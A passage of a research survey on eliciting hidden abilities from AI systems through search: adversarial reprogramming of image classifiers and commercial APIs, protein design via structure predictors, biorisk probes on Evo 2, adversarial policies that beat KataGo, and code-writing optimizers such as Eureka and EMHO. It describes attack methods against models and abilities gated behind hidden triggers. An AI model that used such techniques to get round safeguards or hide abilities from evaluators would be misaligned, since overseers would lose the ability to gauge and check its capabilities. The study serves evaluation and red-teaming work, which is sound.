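On each task, the search without access to the weights scored less than three points below the search with access. Fine-tuning did worse than either search, although it was often the strongest method in the tests on planted abilities. The medical datasets were small, and the fine-tuned model barely beat guessing on the autism task, so a more careful training run might have done better.

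The researchers also reprogrammed commercial services whose design they didn't know. One was Clarifai's service for checking pictures for gore, drugs and nudity. They used about 23,800 queries, costing $23.04, to get it to identify autism from brain scans with 67.3% accuracy. Using 15 directions per step instead of 25 reduced the cost to $13.52 and the accuracy to 65.1%.

Random directions made this affordable. The frame around a brain scan has about 148,000 numbers, so changing each one separately for a batch of 20 pictures would take nearly three million queries, or about $2,900 at Clarifai's price, for a single step of the search. With 25 random directions, a step takes 520 queries and costs about 50 cents.

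Black-box searches still often rely on estimates of this kind, according to *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026). Another recent approach is to query the service once, use its answers to prepare a local model, and run the search on that. This saves queries, but a success would only show what the local model can do, so an evaluator would have to try the finished frame on the original system too.

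### When a search installs an ability

Suppose a search makes a photograph classifier read digits with 95% accuracy. The network may have learned to detect lines and curves from photographs, and the frame may make use of that skill. But even a large network with random weights computes many features of an image, and a search over 264,000 numbers might find a combination of those features that separates the digits, in which case the search would have installed the ability.

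Elsayed and colleagues ran the same search on untrained copies of their six networks. Two scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, two scored under 20% and one reached 45.4%, but the untrained ResNet V2 50 scored 93.3%, almost as high as its trained version. They concluded that the original training matters, but suggested that the other untrained networks might have failed for a simple reason, such as badly scaled signals.

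Englert and Lazić followed up that suggestion in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022). Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network to record averages, and left the weights random. They also blended each digit with the pattern across the whole image, instead of putting it in the middle of a frame.

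When the digit made up about 5% of the blend, six untrained networks scored between 72.0% and 91.8%, with five above 88%. Much of the earlier difference between trained and untrained networks therefore seems to have come from how the researchers set up the untrained ones.

Englert and Lazić also proved that this can happen in a simple case, and the proof shows how a search can install an ability. Take a network with one layer of k units and random weights:

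$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\; w_j^{\top} x)$$

On a task with two classes, some units happen to push the output towards the right answer and others push it towards the wrong one. Adding a fixed pattern to every input changes the signal into each unit by a fixed amount. If the network has no more units than inputs, some pattern will leave the helpful units unchanged and push the unhelpful ones far below zero, where they usually output nothing. Under further conditions on the sizes and the difficulty of the task, the expected accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100%. The network has learned nothing, and the pattern works because someone who knew the task selected which parts of the network to use.

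Training can even make reprogramming harder. In the same simple setting, Englert and Lazić proved that long training on certain easily separated data can produce a network that no pattern can reprogram for some tasks, with accuracy on those tasks falling towards 50%. Failing to reprogram a network therefore doesn't show that the network has learned little.

The digit results in the first table are therefore weak evidence about what the classifiers learned from photographs. Neither team tested untrained networks on counting or CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much training contributed to the results on those two tasks.

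### Using untrained networks as a control

The results on untrained networks suggest a general check for installed abilities, which is to run the same search, with the same budget, on an untrained copy of the target. If the untrained copy does about as well, the target's success is not evidence that it learned the ability in training. If the copy does much worse, training probably contributed.

A comparison with an untrained copy is needed here to show whether the network's training mattered. The earlier check for replaced models, which swaps in random outputs, is not enough because a reprogrammed classifier would pass it, since the frame is useless without the network.

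In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues used the comparison on image classifiers that they reprogrammed to classify text and DNA. Their search learns a small tile of pixels for each word or DNA letter, and the tiles are arranged in the same order as the words or letters to form an image.

| Task | ResNet-50, trained (%) | ResNet-50, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
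| Whether a film review is favourable | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia article (14 topics) | 96.3 | 30.1 |
| Type of junction in a gene (3 types) | 94.5 | 48.6 |

On film reviews, training on photographs made little difference, and the best score came from an untrained network of a different design, a vision transformer. This is probably because the search can give favourable words tiles of one colour and unfavourable words tiles of another, so the network only has to compare the amounts of each colour. A standard program that counts words and ignores their order scores 88.5% on the same reviews.

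Because DNA has only four letters, the tiles can carry much less information about the answer. Counting letters gives 51.4% on the gene task, so the network has to use their order. The trained vision transformer did much better on this task than the untrained one. But an untrained Inception network reached 91.2%, compared with 95.1% after training. The result for one untrained network may not hold for another, so an evaluator's control would have to be an untrained network of the same design as the target.

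The control doesn't involve words, and the developer of an unfamiliar system could easily make an untrained copy of it. Running the control roughly doubles the computation the search needs. It also requires care, because Englert and Lazić's results changed greatly with one detail of the setup. On a new architecture, researchers may not know which details matter. If the untrained copy fails for a trivial reason, an ability that the search installed would look like one the system already had.

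An installed ability can still be dangerous if the target makes that ability much easier to obtain. But someone who can install digit reading in an untrained network already has the labelled pictures needed to train a small digit reader directly.

### Smaller searches and better readings of the output

A search that can change very little is less able to add a new capability to the model. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) tested this with networks trained to recognise upright digits. The new task was to say whether a digit lying on its side was odd or even. The search could turn the picture to any of four angles and assign "odd" or "even" to each of the network's ten answers. That gives 4 × 2^10, or 4,096, combinations, far fewer than a frame of 264,000 adjustable numbers allows.

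| What the search could change | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Limited relabelling only | 43.9 |
| Any relabelling, no rotation | 39.8 |
| Rotation and limited relabelling | 36.1 |
| Rotation and any relabelling | 1.0 |
| Rotation and any relabelling, untrained network | 43.6 |

These figures are for the simpler of two networks, with 3,200 labelled examples. "Limited relabelling" means splitting the ten digits into two groups at a single point, such as below five versus five and above. With both kinds of change available, 50 examples were enough to reach the same 1% error. The untrained network performed close to chance, so this is much stronger evidence of a real ability than the digit results with a frame.

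Ye and colleagues also proved that the remaining error of such a search, even with unlimited examples, splits into two parts. Let R\* be the lowest error that any method could reach. For a change g to the input, let R_all(g) be the lowest error with any relabelling of the outputs, and R_H(g) the lowest error with the relabellings that the search may use. The gap between the search's best result and R\* is then

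$$\min_{g}\; \Big\{\, \big[R_{\text{all}}(g) - R^{*}\big] + \big[R_{H}(g) - R_{\text{all}}(g)\big] \,\Big\}$$

The left-hand bracket is information that the network has lost. If the network gives a sideways 4 and a sideways 7 the same label, no relabelling can separate them, so the evaluator has to change the input. The right-hand bracket is information that is still in the outputs but that the permitted relabellings can't use. To recover it, the evaluator should read the outputs differently.

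The small search succeeded partly because the researchers had turned the digits sideways themselves and then included rotation among the options. An evaluator of an unfamiliar system wouldn't know which change to include, and would need a larger search space to have a good chance of including the right one. A larger space makes it easier to install an ability rather than find one and, according to another result from Ye and colleagues, may take more labelled examples to search reliably.

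Evaluators can also overlook what is already in the output. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, observed that most earlier methods used only a few of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 scores. Their method uses all of them. It passes the labelled pictures through the classifier once and records the average set of scores μ for each new category c, along with how the scores vary together, Σ. A new picture with scores z goes to the category with the highest value of

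$$g_c(z) = z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

where π_c is the category's share of the examples. In effect, the method compares the new scores with each category's average and gives less weight to differences that are common within a category.

A ResNet-18 averaged 68.6% accuracy on 12 tasks without any search for a better frame. The strongest earlier method averaged 56.3%, even though it adjusted both the frame and the way of reading the scores over 200 passes through the data. Accuracy rose from 14.3% to 34.9% on identifying car models but fell from 82.1% to 72.3% on house numbers, so changing the input still helps with some tasks.

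Li and colleagues' method learns from labelled examples, so it too could install part of an ability, and it would be useful to compare against an untrained copy. It also needs the full list of scores, which some online services don't return. But it takes so little computing that an evaluator could try it before starting a compute-heavy search over inputs.

### Turning protein predictors into protein designers

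A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Some neural networks predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. Researchers found that searching over the inputs of such a network could help with the reverse task of inventing new proteins.

Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, started with random sequences. For a random sequence, the predictor gives only a vague idea of how far apart the amino acids will be. The search made small changes to the sequence and tended to keep those that made the prediction sharper. Let $p_{ij}(b)$ be the predicted probability that amino acids i and j are at distance b, and $q_{ij}(b)$ the probability for a generic protein of the same length. The score was essentially the average, over all pairs, of

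$$\sum_{b} p_{ij}(b)\, \log \frac{p_{ij}(b)}{q_{ij}(b)}$$

This score is zero when the prediction is no more specific than the generic one, and it grows as the predicted shape becomes more definite. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, so blind guessing would have been hopeless, but the score rose with each small improvement.

The researchers made 129 of the resulting proteins in the laboratory. Of these, 27 (about 21%) were well-behaved and gave measurements consistent with the predicted structure. The team worked out the detailed structures of three, which closely matched the predictions.

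It is harder to credit the search alone for this success than for the digit results. The frame for reading digits came from thousands of labelled digits, but the protein search received no examples of sequences that fold. Most of the information about which sequences fold must have come from the predictor, which had learned it from natural proteins. Laboratory tests then checked the results independently of the score.

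A protein can have a definite shape without doing anything useful, so designers who want a protein to do something need a different score. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target protein. BindCraft adjusts the new protein's sequence by following gradients through AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor. People chose what the score rewards and how much weight each term gets. The terms include AlphaFold2's confidence in the new protein's shape and in its contact with the target.

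Between 10% and 100% of the designs tested in the laboratory attached to their targets, depending on the target. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 21%, which measured folding. They are high for this kind of work, where researchers had often screened thousands of candidates to find a few that worked.

A search that relies on a predictor's confidence can also find sequences that the predictor wrongly rates highly, much as a frame of pixels can exploit a classifier. BindCraft reduces this risk by having another network redesign part of each sequence, then filtering the candidates with a differently trained version of AlphaFold2 and physics-based scores. Laboratory tests are the final check. An evaluator of an unfamiliar system would need a comparable test outside the system, or the search might find only inputs that the system is confidently wrong about.

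The searches used no words, but people had the idea of running a predictor in reverse, defined the scores and decided what would count as success in the laboratory. A search that only varied the inputs of AlphaFold2 to get more accurate predictions would not have revealed that the network could help to design proteins.

### What plain use of a genome model missed

Genome models learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, an open genome model, excluded viruses that infect people and other complex organisms from its training data to make it less useful for causing harm. In ordinary use, Evo 2 did badly on these viruses, so the precaution seemed to have worked.

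*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better elicitation would change that conclusion. One test compared the model's ranking of mutations with rankings from laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
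| Plain use of Evo 2 | 0.034 |
| Evo 2 after fine-tuning | 0.164 |
| Probe on Evo 2's internal signals, without fine-tuning | 0.151 to 0.159 |

A probe is a simple formula that predicts the measurements from a model's internal signals. The range comes from two ways of choosing which layer to use. The probe's test set was slightly smaller than the one used for the first two rows. After fine-tuning, Evo 2 did about as well as a protein model whose developers had not left these viruses out of its training data.

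Plain use had therefore found only about a fifth of what the other methods found. Even so, the ability is weak, because a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues call it modest and say people could not readily exploit it to cause harm.

The probe did almost as well before fine-tuning, and further training barely improved it. This suggests that much of the relevant information was already inside Evo 2, and that fine-tuning mainly brought it into the output. Fine-tuning might still have added new information, because it used the kind of data that the developers had left out. Li and colleagues' image classifiers were a milder case, because the unused information was already in their output.

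The probe also learned from laboratory measurements, so part of the ability may have come from the probe's training rather than from Evo 2. To check, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. The best result with Evo 2 was 52.8% higher than the result with Llama, which implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama. The probe could therefore reach about two thirds of its best score without a genome model, and Evo 2's training probably accounts for the rest. An untrained copy of Evo 2 would be a closer comparison, because Llama has a different design.

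An optimizer could run fine-tuning and probes automatically, since both need only a score and access to the weights. The score came from years of laboratory work on the effects of mutations. If nobody had measured an ability, the optimizer would have no data to fit a probe to.

Language models have begun to appear in audits of such systems, though in a minor role. *Biosecurity-Aware AI* (Zhan, 2025) describes an automated auditor for protein models that predict whether a mutation causes disease. The auditor adds a learned string of numbers to the model's input, measures how much worse the predictions get, and has a language model write a report. On two heart conditions, the attack lowered a model's probability of ranking a harmful mutation above a harmless one by 0.04 to 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attack also changed the models' weights, so it is unclear how much the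 added input did by itself. The auditor found a weakness in a known ability and didn't look for new abilities. Gradient descent did the searching, and the language model only explained results that a fixed threshold had already helped classify as high risk.

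## Go programs and robot controllers: searching through actions and code

An optimizer can adjust a single fixed input, such as a frame of pixels, until the score stops rising. Go programs and robot controllers need a different kind of search because their best next action depends on what has already happened. An optimizer can search through whole sequences of moves by playing against a Go program. For a robot, a language model can write code that trains the controller or wraps around it.

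### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than the best people. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another network, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023, first posted in 2022).

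They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights. This is slightly more than black-box access to a Go server, which would show only the moves KataGo finally plays. The training repeated four steps.

1. Play. The adversary, which starts with random weights, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. Look ahead. Before each move, the adversary explores possible continuations. It uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
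3. Learn. Training adjusts the adversary using only its own moves, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. Advance. Once the adversary wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, or one that looks further ahead.

Including KataGo's own look-ahead in the step 2 predictions would multiply the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines, so the predictions leave it out, and they were good enough without it.

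An adversary network with random weights would lose almost every game against the latest KataGo and learn little. KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training, so the adversary could start by playing against a weak one. Training it to predict details such as who would own each point on the board also helped it learn from games it lost.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained again. This time the adversary learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. The table shows how often the ring strategy won.

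| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Won by the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and at 10 million it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Finding the passing trick had taken only 0.13%.

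### A winning strategy that loses to amateurs

The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It leads KataGo into building a group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A person would see the danger much earlier. The adversary trained only against KataGo, so training rewarded whatever worked against KataGo, whether or not it was good Go.

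People could copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

The adversary itself transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. The search had found the strategy, but Pelrine understood why it worked, so he could adapt it to a new opponent.

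KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people first noticed the programs' trouble with ring-shaped groups in about 2020 or 2021, before the adversary found it. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had already turned this weakness into a way of winning. The adversary did so starting from random weights and with no text to draw on, which makes it a cleaner case of discovery by search than the prompts that language models write.

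### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, equal to about half of what it had already had, the adversary won 47% of games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

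In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences by training a new adversary against each one, usually starting from an older adversary. The table gives the results when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

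| Defence | Won by the new adversary (%) |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 27 |
| Practice on more such positions, May 2024 version | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training against a learning adversary | 42 |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78 |

Each defence worked against attacks the program had practised on. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries, but adversaries could beat it again by slightly changing the shape of the ring. Attacking used 18 times as much computing as defending in those nine rounds.

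One adversary found a different weakness. To encourage it to explore, the researchers started it from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned to make rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo looked further ahead. An evaluator who always continued from the best attack so far would probably have missed this weakness.

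The vision transformer is the most relevant test for unfamiliar architectures. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this caused the problem with large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer to play Go about as well as the best human players. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 positions per move. After more training, the adversary reached the 78% win rate shown in the table.

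An attacker trained against one kind of network adapted to another. But the rules of Go stayed the same, and both kinds of network had learned by playing against themselves. The researchers suspect that this shared training method causes the weakness. A new system might differ in its training and inputs as well as its internal design.

Newer designs may be harder to beat. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, this lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. Recorded games are a weak test, because earlier defences also worked until someone trained a new attacker. KataGo had released its own transformer network by August 2026, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, but nobody appears to have published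 a test of it against a newly trained adversary.

### What made the search possible without words

The rules of Go supplied much of what an evaluator of an unfamiliar system would have to work out. A player can place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass, so the adversary always had a complete list of valid inputs. A program can count the points and determine the winner, so nobody had to design a score or judge the results. A computer can also play game after game without a person or a physical board.

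The adversary's goal was also fixed in advance. Like GPT-Red, it looked for a failure. Winning a game was enough to prove one, but a win does not show what KataGo can do besides play Go.

Go players could also understand the result. Pelrine could see from a game record that KataGo had overlooked a ring. If people couldn't follow the target system's behaviour, the win rate would still show that the attack worked, but nobody could explain why or recognise the same weakness elsewhere.

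Robots lack most of these advantages. A motor command can take any value in a range, no rule determines whether a robot has folded a towel well, and real robots are slow and break. Simulators solve the speed problem. To address the other problems, researchers have turned to language models that write code.

### Eureka: writing rewards for robot controllers

A typical controller reads numbers such as joint angles and outputs motor commands, so a language model can't tell it what to do. It can, however, write the reward function, a short program that gives the controller points while it trains. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4. If M is the simulator, A_M(R) the controller that results from training with reward R, and F the score on the task, the search looks for

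$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; F\big(A_M(R)\big)$$

F often gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so an untrained controller learns very little from it. A good R gives partial credit for progress toward success. Eureka searches for such an R in four steps.

1. Read. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in words, and the parts of the simulator's code that show what it can measure and control.
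2. Write. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. Train. A separate program trains a controller with each one and scores the controllers with F.
4. Report. Another program turns the training record of the best one into text, listing how F and each part of the reward changed over time. GPT-4 uses this to write the next 16.

Five rounds from each of five fresh starts produce 400 reward functions per task. In the published example, a robot hand has to turn an object. One draft gave more points the further the fingertips were from the object, which would teach the hand to stay away from it. The revised version gave more points the closer the fingertips were, made the reward for correct rotation more sensitive, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

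People had already written reward functions for all 29 tasks, which involved ten simulated robots. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The 83% seems to include ties, because their breakdown counts Eureka as equal or better on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. The other training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But GPT-4 could test hundreds of candidates on every task, which few people would have the patience to do.

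Without the text report, GPT-4 saw only how F changed during training, and the average normalised score on the set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was much larger on the complicated robots. Meta-Harness also got much worse without its traces. Eureka shows that a program can produce a useful trace for a target that writes nothing, if someone knows which numbers to record.

Eureka trains new behaviour instead of drawing out existing behaviour. The controllers usually start with no skills, so an evaluation would count their success as an ability added by training.

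One experiment comes closer to elicitation. The researchers wanted a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first trained a controller to turn the pen to random positions, then trained it further on the spinning sequence, and it spun the pen many times in a row. A controller trained only on the sequence couldn't complete one spin, and neither could the first controller before its extra training. The controller trained only on the sequence serves as a control, like the untrained copies of image networks. The comparison suggests that the first stage of training had given the controller something useful for spinning, even though it couldn't yet spin the pen.

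People supplied F in all the main experiments. To see what happens without it, the researchers had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to change. In a test with 20 other people, most preferred the resulting run, though it was slightly slower, to the one Eureka had found using F. F had rewarded speed and had not penalized Eureka's earlier gait for looking unstable.

### EMHO: improving the software around an embodied agent

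An optimizer can also work without changing the model's weights. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea behind Meta-Harness to embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world. The agents used Qwen models that read both text and pictures, but their environment does not explain failures.

In EMHO, as in Meta-Harness, an optimizer reads the traces and scores of earlier rounds and then edits the harness. The traces record what the agent saw, planned and did, and how the simulator responded. EMHO keeps the new version only if it solves more tasks. The same model was both optimizer and target, as in some of the prompt searches.

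The researchers ran ten rounds for each of ten types of task, five involving navigation and five involving moving objects with a robot arm. The table gives average success rates for the larger model, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Tasks | Starting harness (%) | Best harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, tasks used in the search | 54.7 | 67.3 |
| Navigation, new tasks | 66.0 | 75.3 |
| Robot arm, tasks used in the search | 23.9 | 44.2 |
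| Robot arm, new tasks | 26.4 | 39.4 |

These figures are somewhat too high because, for each type of task, the researchers report the best score any version reached on the new tasks, and an evaluator couldn't have known in advance which version that would be. In several runs, later versions kept their gains on the search tasks while their scores on new tasks stalled or fell.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the starting harness once, after showing it some example tasks but no results from running the harness. Averaged over both halves of the tasks, the starting harness solved about 60% of the navigation tasks, Opus's version 68% and EMHO's best versions 71%. For the robot arm, the figures were about 25%, 28% and 42%. General knowledge about agents was thus enough to nearly match EMHO on navigation, but the optimizer needed to see what went wrong in earlier runs to get most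 of the improvement on the robot arm.

### Failures that don't explain themselves

When a program fails a test, the error message often identifies the faulty line. A simulator gives much less information. In the navigation tasks, it reported only whether each move was valid or blocked. In the arm tasks, it returned −1 for an invalid action, 0 for a valid one that didn't finish the task and 1 for success, along with whether the arm was holding anything. If the arm carries out its plan perfectly but reaches for the wrong spot, the result is 0, and the cause could be anywhere in the plan.

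EMHO's optimizer first addressed the failures it could observe. An early rule barred the agent from repeating a blocked move. Later versions made it turn after several blocked directions, and eventually choose a detour based on the target's location and the distance needed to clear the obstacle. The share of valid moves immediately after a blocked one rose from about 44% to 68%.

Failures without a signal took longer because the optimizer had to notice that an agent was making no progress even though every move succeeded, for example when it kept turning on the spot. The optimizer added checks that compare successive pictures to see whether the target is getting closer. Long runs of turning fell from about 10% to 3%, but the arm still repeated an identical failed plan about 18% of the time, down from 21%.

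On one type of navigation task, the researchers also varied what the optimizer could read. The starting harness solved 60.0% of these tasks. The search raised this to 63.3% when the optimizer could read only the current harness and its score, and to 76.7% when it could read the full records and history. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 tasks, which would mean gains of one task and five tasks. The difference is in the same direction as the results for Meta-Harness and Eureka, but it is too small to prove much by itself.

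EMHO's instructions contained many human decisions. They specified which files the optimizer could edit, required it to cite evidence for each change, and banned it from using hidden information from the simulator or writing solutions for one particular task. Rules like these make it harder to replace the model with an ordinary program, as coding agents did in the household game. But the gains didn't come only from the model, because the agent also learned to make better use of separate programs for estimating depth and outlining objects.

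### How far code can replace words

Code can be the most complete substitute for words as a way to act on the target, because it can set inputs, rewards and internal settings that words can't. *Recurrent-Depth VLA*, by Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026), describes a robot controller that runs some of its layers in a loop, like the recurrent-depth language models. The table shows how the controller's average success on a standard set of simulated tasks depends on the number of passes through the loop.

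| Passes | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 92.6 |
| 24 | 93.1 |
| 32 | 92.1 |

The controller takes instructions in words, but only code can change the number of passes. Code can also change a less obvious setting, a threshold that ends the passes once the planned action stops changing. With a loose threshold, the controller averaged 3.4 passes and completed 72.1% of the tasks, while with a stricter one it averaged 7.9 passes and completed 92.5%.

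Code is a weaker substitute when the task is to read the target's behaviour. A program can record and summarise thousands of numbers, but someone has to choose which ones to record. Eureka's reports listed only the score and the parts of the reward that GPT-4 had written, so an unexpected skill that affected neither would have gone unnoticed. The program that examines robots using a fixed list of facts has the same limitation.

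Code is the weakest substitute for the ideas that optimizers take from text, because the code people write is full of words. GPT-4 could tell what each number in the simulator meant from variable names like "fingertip_pos" and "object_rot". It had certainly read about hands, pens and robots, though the tasks themselves were too new for it to have read much about them. Starting Eureka from a human-written reward also worked better than either people or Eureka alone on every task the researchers tried. They suggest that people are good at picking out the measurements that matter and less good at combining them.

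People might not know what an unfamiliar system's measurements mean. Running Eureka without the task description, and with its variables renamed x1, x2 and so on, would show how much hints from the description and variable names matter, but nobody appears to have tried this. The KataGo adversary started without such hints, and it needed about six years of processor time and a series of easier opponents to make up for their absence.

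## Why a search can miss an ability that is present

After KataGo's developers retrained it, the old adversary won no games against it, but after more training the adversary won nearly half. Anyone who had stopped at the first result would have thought the weakness was gone. Any failed search could mean either that the target lacks the ability or that the search missed it. Simple mathematics shows when a miss is likely, and there are reasons to think that some abilities would escape even a very good optimizer.

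### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose an optimizer makes n tries, x₁ to x_n, from a search space X. Let X_all contain everything that anyone could ever change about the system or its inputs. Then

$$\max_{i \le n} s(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} s(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X_{\text{all}}} s(x)$$

The left value is the best score the search found, the middle value is the best score its search space allows, and the right value is the best score the system can reach. A bigger budget can bring the search closer to the middle value but never past it. For example, a prompt optimizer working on a recurrent-depth model with r fixed at 1 can't find what the model can do only at higher r, however long it runs. For the same reason, prompts failed to bring out the coding ability of the circuit-broken model from Hofstätter's team. Fine-tuning succeeded because it adds the weights to the search space.

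The best score is a true lower bound only if neither luck nor an installed ability has inflated it.

Safety tests that look for a system's worst behaviour have the same limitation. The system may be capable of worse behaviour than the testers find, so these tests tend to underestimate the risk.

If a random search fails, inputs that reveal the ability are probably rare, but they may still exist. When n inputs drawn at random all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the possible inputs reveal the ability. After 3,000 failures, that limit is about one in a thousand, so if there are a trillion possible inputs, up to about a billion could still reveal the ability.

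Redwood Research describes a way to get an upper bound by having a red team stand in for the people the developer is worried about. If the team has more labour and skill than those people, its best result should be at least as good as theirs. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. The developer has to repeat the comparison as methods improve. An automated optimizer could serve as the red team, but on a new architecture nobody would know whether it was better than the optimizers available to attackers.

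This kind of bound also covers only what people could get the system to do. The system could still behave dangerously by itself when it receives an input that testers never tried.

A reply in the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* proposes forecasts instead of strict guarantees. Evaluators would estimate a 95% range for a model's ability and act if the top of that range crossed a threshold. The writer expects scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with size and training, to help with these estimates, but the first system of a new kind would have no scaling laws of its own.

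### An ability behind a 40-bit key

Suppose a system shows an ability only when its input contains a particular 40-bit string. There are 2^40 possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion. If the evaluator learns only whether each try succeeded, finding the right string by checking them one by one takes about 550 billion tries on average, or about 17 years at a thousand tries per second.

Now suppose the score rises with each correct bit. The evaluator can then find the correct key in about 40 tries by starting with any key, flipping one bit at a time and keeping the changes that raise the score.

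In intermediate cases, the score rises only when a whole group of bits is right. With groups of b bits, the search takes about (40/b) × 2^(b−1) tries.

| What raises the score | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| The whole key | 550 billion |
| Either half of the key | 1 million |
| Any group of eight bits | 640 |
| Any single bit | 40 |

The rows have the same key length and differ only in feedback. Even feedback on half the key at a time reduces the work by a factor of about 500,000.

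Knowing how to elicit an ability often means knowing which signs of partial progress to score. Someone who tests models for hacking knows that an attack usually has stages, such as finding a service that accepts connections, identifying its software, crashing it and running code on it. Scoring each stage gives the optimizer several likelier successes to find instead of one very unlikely one. Similarly, the people who wrote rewards for robot hands knew that a hand has to get close to an object before it can turn it.

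With an unfamiliar system, people may not know what the stages are. An optimizer could propose some, as GPT-4 did for robots, but it can't confirm that they matter until some attempts have succeeded. A badly chosen sign of progress can also be worse than none. If the evaluator gave a point for every 1 in the key, the search would quickly reach a string of forty 1s and stop there, almost certainly with the wrong key.

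### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so we can't expect an optimizer to do well on every target without such hints.

In their setting, there is a finite set of inputs and a finite set of scores, and a problem f assigns a score to every input. A search method a chooses each new input using the scores so far, and never tries the same input twice. Let d be the list of scores after m tries. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

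$$\sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_1) \;=\; \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

For example, if three inputs each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. Any method that tries two of the inputs finds a 1 for six of the eight problems. A rule such as "if the first input fails, try its neighbour" doesn't help, because every problem in which the neighbour scores 1 is matched by an otherwise identical one in which it scores 0.

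The theorem covers random guessing too. It even covers a method that deliberately moves towards lower scores, which does as well on average as one that moves towards higher ones. A method can therefore do better than guessing only on some problems, and it pays for this on the rest. What matters is how well it suits the problems it is likely to meet:

$$P(d \mid m, a) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a)\, P(f)$$

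where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. Searching with no prior knowledge amounts to treating every f as equally likely, and then nothing favours one optimizer over another.

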